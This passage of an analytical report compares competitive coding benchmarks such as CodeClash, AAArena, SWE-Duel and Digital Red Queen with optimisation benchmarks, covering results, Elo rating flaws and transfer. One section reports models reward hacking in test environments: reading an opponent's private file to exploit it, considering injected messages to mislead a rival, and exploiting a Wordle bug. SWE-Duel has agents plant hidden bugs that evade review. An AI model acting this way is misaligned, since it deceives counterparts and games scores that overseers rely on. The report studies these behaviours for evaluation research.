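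On one past AtCoder contest, two agents, one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, levelled off within a day. The ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both. OpenAI's win with a comparable model is consistent with this, since the 2026 final lasted only two days and Dębiak's guess also implies that people would have caught up with more time. The result comes from a single contest, and a harness that restarted the agents or ran several at once might have kept them ahead for longer.

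### Twelve games against fixed human opponents

Programs compete directly in AAArena, a benchmark released in October 2026, but their opponents never change. Yang, Liu and colleagues built it from an annual competition at Tsinghua University in which people write programs to play a new game each year (*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, 2026). It includes 12 of these games and 1,920 archived programs written by people, whose fixed ratings form a ladder for each game.

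An agent gets the rules, the leaderboard and the code of one mid-ranked human program. It can play its own program against 128 opponents of its choice, counting repeats, and see detailed replays. It can also request 16 full evaluations against every human program in the game, each of which returns an Elo rating, a rank and the result against each opponent. The researchers keep the version with the highest rating, so a late mistake doesn't lower the agent's result. They run each agent three times per game and report the median, so an agent places first only if it reaches the top in at least two runs.

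Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the twelve games, and no model reached first place in the other six. Opus ranked highest among the models, or tied for highest, in every game. The table orders the games by the length of their rules, measured as the number of elements in a formal version.

| Game | Length of rules | Human programs | Rank of Claude Opus 5.5 | Models reaching first place, of 7 |
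|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 3 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 0 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 0 |

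GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each reached first place in four games, and the other four models did so in one to three. Opus ran in Claude Code and the others in Codex, so part of Opus's lead may come from the harness. GPT-6 Sol used about a third as many tokens as Opus.

Yang, Liu and colleagues link weaker results to longer rules, since models topped five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the other six. The number of opponents may also explain this, because it is harder to come first among more programs. The six games that no model topped have 213 human programs on average, compared with 107 for the rest. Rule length alone also doesn't determine how hard a game is, since Go has a length of only 501 by the same measure.

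First place means a higher rating than any human program. A model's program can achieve that even if it loses to the top human program, for example by beating weaker programs more reliably than the top one does. The full evaluations also provide both the feedback and the final score, so an agent may have tuned its program to these particular opponents.

### From 41st place to second in Dorado

In Dorado, two players recruit heroes, mine gold and try to destroy each other's base. If both bases survive to the turn limit, the player with more gold and stronger heroes wins. GLM-5.3 started 41st among the game's 323 human-written programs and reached second place in its last full evaluation. The table shows the main changes to its program.

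| Full evaluation | Change | Elo | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep mining, and attack the enemy base only when it is weak | 1782 | 36 |
| 8 | Stop counting dead heroes as miners, and spread out the living ones | 1863 | 29 |
| 9 | Penalise sending several heroes to one mine more heavily | 1978 | 18 |
| 10 | Keep track of when each mine is open | 2040 | 14 |
| 11 | Concentrate upgrades on two heroes | 2188 | 3 |
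| 16 | Let one hero counter-attack, but only after sustained aggression | 2210 | 2 |

The first gains came from understanding the rules better. Several heroes at one mine produce no more gold than the best miner among them, so the early program was wasting workers. The largest gain, 148 points, came from a change of strategy. But a team of four heroes dropped the program to rank 46, and using a risky ability without conditions dropped it to 43. Each time, the agent went back to its best version before trying something else.

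This record is more informative than a speedup or win rate alone because it links particular edits to their effects. But GLM-5.3 often got stuck in other games. The researchers tripled its budget in four of the games that no model had topped. GLM-5.3 then made no progress in Generals or LOTA, but rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from ninth to sixth in AntWar2.

Detailed replays seem to help. In three games, GLM-5.3 ranked 1st, 9th and 15th with replays, and 11th, 22nd and 23rd when it learned only whether it had won. The evidence that agents can get past a plateau by studying other players' matches is weaker. In Miracle, GLM-5.3 ranked 15th when it studied other players' matches and 26th in the main test, where it studied its own. But it also ranked 15th with its own matches in the replay comparison, apparently under the same settings as the main test, so the difference may be due to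 chance.

Most of the final programs rely on simple decision rules. Yang, Liu and colleagues sorted the decision-making code of all 84 by type and found that 79% of it consisted of fixed rules or hand-weighted scores for possible moves. Code that simulates future moves made up more than a tenth of only seven programs. Running speed therefore probably mattered little in most of these games.

### Opponents that keep improving

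A program that beats one opponent may only be exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a growing set of opponents produces more widely successful programs. They used Core War, the game in which programs try to crash each other in shared memory.

The method starts with one program. In each round, it searches for a new program that does well against all the earlier winners at once, then adds that program to the opponents for the next round. The older programs stay unchanged. GPT-4.1 mini edits the programs, and a simulator tests each new version. The method groups programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design.

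A battle between *N* programs has *N* points, spread evenly over its duration, and the surviving programs share them equally at every moment. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, each gets half a point for the first half and the survivor gets a whole point for the second, making the final score 1.5 to 0.5. A program therefore scores more by surviving and by crashing its opponent early.

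For comparison, the researchers evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or drew. But the average evolved program beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialists. When the opponents accumulated from round to round, the new programs did better on average against 317 human programs that the search had not used as opponents. One of the best beat 80.1% of them. Keeping old opponents also led to fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

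Part of this improvement may come from extra search, because each round builds on the winners of earlier rounds. But more search against a single opponent would probably have produced a narrower specialist, so the changing opponents are a plausible cause. The experiment compares ways of developing a program and doesn't rank models. In early trials, larger models gave no significant improvement over GPT-4.1 mini.

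Other contests use changing opponents to compare models. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe CATArena, in which agents revise their programs between tournament rounds and can read their rivals' code. ProxyWar, another 2026 contest between models' game-playing programs, also tests whether models can repair code.

### Hiding and finding bugs

Rivals can also compete by setting each other's tasks. In *SWE-Duel*, released in October 2026, one agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in the new code. Another agent then reviews that code without being told that it contains a bug.

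For example, an agent might add a function that is meant to export all sales between two dates but deliberately leaves out the last day. The feature's tests could still pass if none of them included a sale on that day. The reviewer has to find the fault by reading the code or writing a new test. It can't delete the feature, because the feature's tests would then fail.

Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, admit a task only if it passes three checks:

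1. Before the author adds the bug, the new feature must pass its own tests and the project's existing tests. This shows that any later fault comes from the bug.
2. With the bug in place, all those tests must still pass. The author also writes secret tests, which must pass on the clean version and fail on the faulty one. This shows that the bug exists and that the visible tests don't reveal it.
3. A fresh session of the same agent, with no memory of the bug, must repair the code using only what a reviewer will see. This shows that the task has a solution that someone can find.

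The agent has five attempts to produce a valid task for each project. If all five fail, its opponents win that turn. Otherwise, the reviewer wins if its version passes the visible and secret tests, and the author wins if it doesn't.

The main tournament had 11 combinations of model and harness, 15 projects and 1,500 turns. The table shows both versions of its two leading models.

| Model and harness | Overall rank | Turns won as author | Turns won as reviewer | Matches won, drawn, lost |
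|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 1 | 11.3% | 98.7% | 8, 1, 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent | 2 | 27.3% | 88.7% | 8, 0, 2 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 3 | 10.4% | 97.0% | 5, 3, 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 8 | 7.3% | 87.3% | 2, 2, 6 |

GPT-5.5 was the top reviewer because it missed almost no faults. Excluding automatic wins, it repaired 98.3% of the faulty features when run in the Codex harness. It did nearly as well in the other harness, so the result seems to be due to the model rather than the harness.

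Opus 4.8 led as an author because other agents missed its bugs more often. To compare all the authors against the same reviewer, Minn and colleagues had GLM-5.2 attempt every task. GLM-5.2 failed four of the 15 tasks that Opus wrote in mini-SWE-agent, compared with one of 13 by GPT-5.5 in either harness. Opus also filled all 15 of its places, so its opponents got no automatic wins.

The third check prevents an agent from planting a bug that it could not find itself. This check can't explain why GPT-5.5's bugs were easier to find, since GPT-5.5 was the best at finding bugs. Planting a subtle bug seems to be partly a different skill from finding one.

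Opus's lead as an author is less certain than GPT-5.5's lead as a reviewer. It is based on 15 tasks, which the tournament reused for every opponent, so a few especially hard ones could account for much of it. In Claude Code, the same model won only 7.3% of its turns as author. The harness may have caused some of that difference, but with so few tasks, chance may have too.

The overall order also depends on the scoring rule. Opus won 174 of its 300 turns and GPT-5.5 won 165 of its 300, but GPT-5.5 ranks first because the rating counts whole matches, regardless of margin, and it lost one fewer match. The top six entrants form a leading group whose order is uncertain.

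The tasks seem mostly fair. The researchers had each author's model try the blind repair three more times on 44 of them. It succeeded every time on 35 tasks and twice on eight more. The researchers also read 50 of the 158 submissions that failed only the secret tests. In 45 cases the reviewer had missed the bug, in three the tests had rejected a valid repair, and two were unclear.

Since entrants write the tasks, stronger entrants could make the contest harder. Minn and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek V4 Pro review tasks from three successive GLM models. DeepSeek failed on one of 12 tasks from GLM-5.1, none of 13 from GLM-5.2 and six of 14 from GLM-5.3. The increase with the newest model supports the idea, but the evidence comes from one family of models and 39 tasks.

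## What competition adds and what it leaves out

Yang and colleagues built CodeClash because they thought existing coding benchmarks, including the optimisation ones, missed much of what software developers do. Their case amounts to four claims:

- Optimisation tasks are solitary, so a model never has to anticipate or answer a rival.
- The objectives of these tasks are narrow, usually just running time.
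- Real software work serves broad goals, such as raising revenue, so developers must choose their own subgoals and adapt to competitors.
- Code arenas measure how well models can do this.

### Solitary tasks and real work

In most optimisation tasks, programs do not interact with an opponent. Even if a benchmark compares each program with the fastest one any entrant has produced, the best plan is still to write the fastest correct program possible. In a contest between programs, the best program can depend on the opponent.

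Tasks without an opponent are also realistic for much software. An engineer who speeds up a weather model has no opponent responding to each change, although one who works on a trading program or spam filter does. Yang and colleagues support their view of real work with examples, including one that needs no rival (reducing costs), but do not estimate how much of that work involves rivals.

Optimisation tasks also require agents to choose subgoals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks, like their own, leave the method to the model. In GSO, an agent has to decide what to measure, which function to change and when to stop.

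### A win is also one objective

The main objection to CodeClash's case is that winning is also a single objective. A designer can add competition to a benchmark without adding multiple objectives, and vice versa.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models that play ten games on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. It gives each model both an Elo rating, which depends on the model's rivals, and a cost index, which doesn't, and then finds the Pareto set for strength and cost. The models play the games themselves instead of writing programs to play them, but a code arena could report its results in the same way.

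| | Result doesn't depend on rivals | Result depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | GSO | CodeClash |
| Several objectives | SWE-Opt (time and memory) | Plomecka and colleagues (rating and cost) |

Yang and colleagues partly concede the point by listing more realistic settings with several objectives, such as cybersecurity and financial markets, as future work.

A defender of CodeClash can reply that winning forces an agent to balance many subgoals. In BattleSnake, for example, a snake loses health every turn and has to eat, and eating makes it longer. A longer snake survives a head-on collision with a shorter one, but it also has more body to run into.

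RoboCode scores a tank for both surviving and doing damage, so an agent has to decide how much danger to accept for a better shot. In a sample result from the CodeClash paper, one tank survived six of ten rounds and the other survived four. Each round survived was worth 60 points, which gave the first tank a lead of 120. Its bullets extended that lead by 133, and it won by 1,362 to 1,109. The losing tank could have won without surviving more rounds if it had done enough extra damage.

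The agent makes these trade-offs to improve a single score. In RoboCode, that score is a weighted sum whose weights the game's designers chose. Speed tasks involve similar trade-offs. For example, a programmer who stores results to avoid recalculating them has to keep the stored data small enough to read quickly. In both cases, anything that doesn't affect the final score is neither rewarded nor penalised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in CodeClash even though it filled its codebases with unused files. Arenas can therefore demand more varied subgoals than speed tasks without necessarily rewarding more objectives.

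### Earning more or winning

Whether an agent has to adapt to its rival depends on the scoring rule. In an invented market of 100 customers, 60 buy only a fast service and 40 buy only a cheap one. Two agents each write a service that can be fast or cheap, but not both. If they make the same choice, they split the customers who want that kind of service equally, and nobody serves the rest. The table shows the agent's customers first, then the rival's.

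| | Rival is fast | Rival is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is fast | 30 to 30 | 60 to 40 |
| Agent is cheap | 40 to 60 | 20 to 20 |

Suppose the score is the agent's own number of customers, which stands for its profit. Against a fast rival, going cheap earns 40 customers instead of 30. Against a cheap rival, going fast earns 60 instead of 20. The best code is the opposite of the rival's, so the agent benefits from finding out what its rival is doing. If the rival is fast with probability *p*, the agent expects:

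customers if fast = 30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 30*p*

customers if cheap = 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 20*p*

The two options are equally good at *p* = 0.8, so the agent should choose the one that uses fewer resources only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival is fast.

Now suppose that only victory counts. Going cheap against a fast rival still earns 40 customers but loses the match 40 to 60. Going fast draws against a fast rival and beats a cheap one, so the agent should go fast whatever the rival does, and it gains nothing by studying the rival. If both agents reason this way, they draw with 30 customers each, and the other 40 get no service. A benchmark that scored only running time would reward the same choice.

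Contests differ in whether the margin of victory counts. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe the platform's first three games: chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception for eight players. In poker, they rank models by the average amount won per 100 hands, and they tell the models to maximise expected winnings because a model could otherwise reasonably choose another aim, such as protecting its chips. In CodeClash, the program with more money wins the round, whatever the margin.

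The best play can depend on whether a program is scored on its winnings or only on finishing ahead. Suppose a program is 50 chips ahead before the last hand. It can fold and lose almost nothing, or make a bet that wins 100 chips 60% of the time and loses 100 otherwise. The bet gains 20 chips on average, so a program scored on winnings should take it. A program that only needs to finish ahead should fold, because the bet would turn an almost certain win into a 40% chance of losing.

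The distinction matters most in games where both sides can gain. One of the ten games that Plomecka and colleagues use is a bargaining game of this kind, but their combined leaderboard records each episode only as a win, draw or loss, so it can't show whether both sides got a good deal.

### Evidence that agents adapt

CodeClash gives agents a reason to study their opponents, but that doesn't show the winners do. Yang and colleagues compared the BattleSnake programs that each model wrote in ten tournaments against the same opponent, scoring how much of the text matched from 0 to 1. In the first round, the average score was 0.63 for o3 and 0.41 for GPT-5. By round 15, GPT-5's had fallen to 0.16.

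One proposed explanation for why the programs diverge is that models respond to their opponents as well as making general improvements. But all ten tournaments were against the same model, and unrelated choices that build up over 15 rounds would also make the programs diverge. The opponent affected the programs' similarity less than the model writing them did. A better test would be to take a program developed against one opponent and check whether it does worse against others.

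Two other results suggest that early design matters more than later adaptation. Agents made most of their changes to the playing program in the first rounds, then made smaller adjustments. In most games, one model usually won nearly all the rounds of a tournament. The 15 rounds of a tournament therefore provide much less information than 15 independent tests would.

Sonnet 4.5's win rate rose during a tournament while GPT-5's fell, so later rounds measure something that a single submission would miss. That could be adaptation to the rival, or just the ability to keep improving a program without breaking it. Researchers could separate the two by testing a model against a rival whose program is frozen after the first round and against one that keeps changing, then comparing the model's progress.

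Other contests limit adaptation by design. AAArena's human-written opponents never change. In SWE-Duel, Minn and colleagues have each agent write its tasks before the tournament starts, so every reviewer faces the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer but prevents an agent from designing a bug to exploit a particular reviewer's weakness.

### Ratings that shift with the pool

A 2× speedup means the same thing after a new model is added, but a CodeClash rating can change, because CodeClash fixes the average rating at 1200. Suppose a ninth model joins the original eight and would rate 1600 on the old scale. The average would rise to (8 × 1200 + 1600)/9, or about 1244, so every rating would have to drop by about 44 points to restore the average, even though the original eight models play no worse than before.

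The differences between their ratings would stay the same, so this shift doesn't affect comparisons within a single table, but it does affect comparisons between tables from different dates. A fixed average also hides general progress, because all the ratings would stay the same if every model's programs improved equally.

Plomecka and colleagues avoid the shift by keeping the average of a set of unchanged baseline models fixed when new models join. AAArena's frozen opponents have the same effect, so Yang, Liu and colleagues can test a new model without changing any earlier result.

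Adding a model to a contest also takes more running time as the pool grows. In CodeClash, a ninth model would have to play 60 tournaments against each of the other eight. At 75 minutes each, that is 600 hours, although many tournaments can run at once. Testing a new model on GSO takes at most 306 hours (102 tasks of up to three hours each), no matter how many models have already been tested.

Contest organisers can schedule fewer matches between two models when it is already clear which is stronger. Plomecka and colleagues estimate how confident they can be about this for each pair. If the confidence is 95% or less, they schedule the full number of matches. Above 95%, they reduce the number, down to zero as confidence approaches certainty. This cut the total number of matches by 61.7%.

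### Cycles that one number can't express

Elo has a more basic problem when a program's strength depends on its opponent. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that a single number per player can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose program A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Each program wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. Elo predicts that each program has a 50% chance of winning any match, although the true chance is 80% or 20%, depending on the opponent.

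The problem gets worse if someone enters a copy of C. The copy also loses to B 80% of the time and beats A 80% of the time, and it draws level with C. If every pair plays equally often, fitting the four ratings gives these results:

| Program | Rating without the copy | Rating with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 1147 |
| B | 1200 | 1253 |
| C | 1200 | 1200 |
| Copy of C | – | 1200 |

B is now first and A last, although no program has changed. The ratings predict that B will beat A 65% of the time, but B wins only 20% of their games. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a method whose results don't change when copies enter. CodeClash's pool contains three OpenAI models and two Claude models. These aren't copies, but if models from the same company share weaknesses, they could distort the ratings similarly but less severely.

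Kumar and colleagues found cycles among evolved Core War programs, although the number fell by 77% when they developed each new program against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. Cycles between programs don't show that language models form cycles too. A model writes a different program in every tournament, so a rating based on many tournaments can average out a cycle between particular programs.

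Cycles can also appear by chance. If three equally strong models play one decisive game per pair, there are eight equally likely sets of results, and two of them are cycles, so about a quarter of such contests would produce a cycle.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo predicted game results well, even though real results depart from the model behind it and players' strengths change over time. Ratings that predict well across a whole pool may still be wrong about a particular pair, so readers who care about one pair need the head-to-head results, which Yang and colleagues publish for every pair of models.

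### Exploitable game engines

A program can also win by exploiting faults in the contest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In one, the score rewards behaviour the designers didn't want, so they have to change the score. In the other, the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule, so they have to repair the environment.

Optimisation benchmarks have both problems, but a contest also gives an agent a rival to spy on or interfere with. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of reward hacking in games, gives several examples. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a file containing its opponent's private instructions. The file showed that the opponent needed only 50 cents for a bus fare, and Gemini then proposed to keep $1.50. In another negotiation, GLM-5 found a file that let it insert messages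 into what its opponent saw, and considered using it to mislead the opponent about the rules.

Other exploits needed no opponent. In the word-guessing game Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the game filled out short guesses with the secret word. These examples show that models will exploit such flaws when they find them, but they come from tests designed to study reward hacking, so they don't show how common the flaws are in code arenas.

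CodeClash makes spying and interference harder by keeping each agent's codebase in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. The arena software runs the programs in another container and gives the agents copies of the logs. Some agents edited their copies, but these edits can't change a result.

A game engine can also favour one side without anyone exploiting it. To check for this, Yang and colleagues ran identical programs against each other for 25 rounds with the players in a fixed order. One game, MIT Battlecode 2025, favoured one position, and shuffling the players removed the advantage. The check can detect small advantages in games that involve chance, because each round normally consists of 1,000 games. A position that won 52% of independent games would win about 90% of such rounds.

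Designers also have to decide which kinds of interference to allow. Programs in Core War are meant to overwrite their opponents' instructions. In a simulated market, the same behaviour would be sabotage, and winning that way would be little evidence of the quality of the service.

### From games to products

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real software. A BattleSnake player, for example, keeps its main logic in one Python file. The feedback is also unusually good, because after each round an agent knows who won and can study up to 1,000 games. By contrast, a company that changes its online shop may wait months to find out whether sales rose because of the change, the season or a competitor's mistake.

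Skill may not transfer even from one kind of game test to another. Three models appear in both CodeClash and the chess results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, where each model chooses its own moves without tools.

| Model | Chess rating | CodeClash rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1009 | 1343 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 1200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 1389 |

The two scales have different zero points, so only differences within a column are meaningful. By the Elo formula, o3 should beat Sonnet 4.5 in about 99% of chess games, but Sonnet is 46 points ahead in CodeClash. Chess is not one of CodeClash's arenas, so the choice of games may explain part of the reversal. But playing a game well and building a program that plays it well are different abilities, and running a successful software product differs even more from either.

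SWE-Duel narrows this gap by using real software projects. However, it tests only how well agents hide and find bugs, not whether they can choose what to build or respond to customers.

### GSO and CodeClash rankings compared

If competition measures something very different from optimisation, the two kinds of benchmark should rank models differently. Published results on both GSO and CodeClash are available for six models. The GSO figures come from the Stanford AIMS Lab's table of results from Shetty and colleagues, before any adjustment for hacks.

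| Model | GSO tasks solved | GSO rank | CodeClash rating | CodeClash rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 1 | 1389 | 1 |
| o3 | 12.5% | 2 | 1343 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 3 | 1360 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 5.0% | 4 | 952 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 5 | 1223 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 6 | 1125 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For *n* models whose ranks differ by *d*, it is:

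1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77

This correlation and the others below are the report's own calculations, and six models are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the GSO order were random, a correlation at least this high would still occur about 5% of the time. The last three models in the GSO column solved four or five tasks each, so a single task could change their order. Hacks could also affect the correlation, because when GSO's developers removed them, o3 lost more places than most models. If o3 moved to last place among these six, the correlation would fall to 0.49.

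GSO's correlation with CodeClash also varies by arena. It is 0.83 for BattleSnake, 0.71 for Core War, 0.66 for RobotRumble, and 0.60 for Halite, poker and RoboCode. In this small sample of six models, GSO correlates more strongly with every arena than Halite and RobotRumble do with each other (0.26).

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the two benchmarks measure the same skill, because models that are better at programming in general should do well on both, whether or not they can adapt to rivals. A better test would run many current models on both benchmarks and on a third task, maintaining real software against competitors. If CodeClash ratings predicted success on that task better than GSO scores alone, competition would measure something useful that optimisation doesn't.
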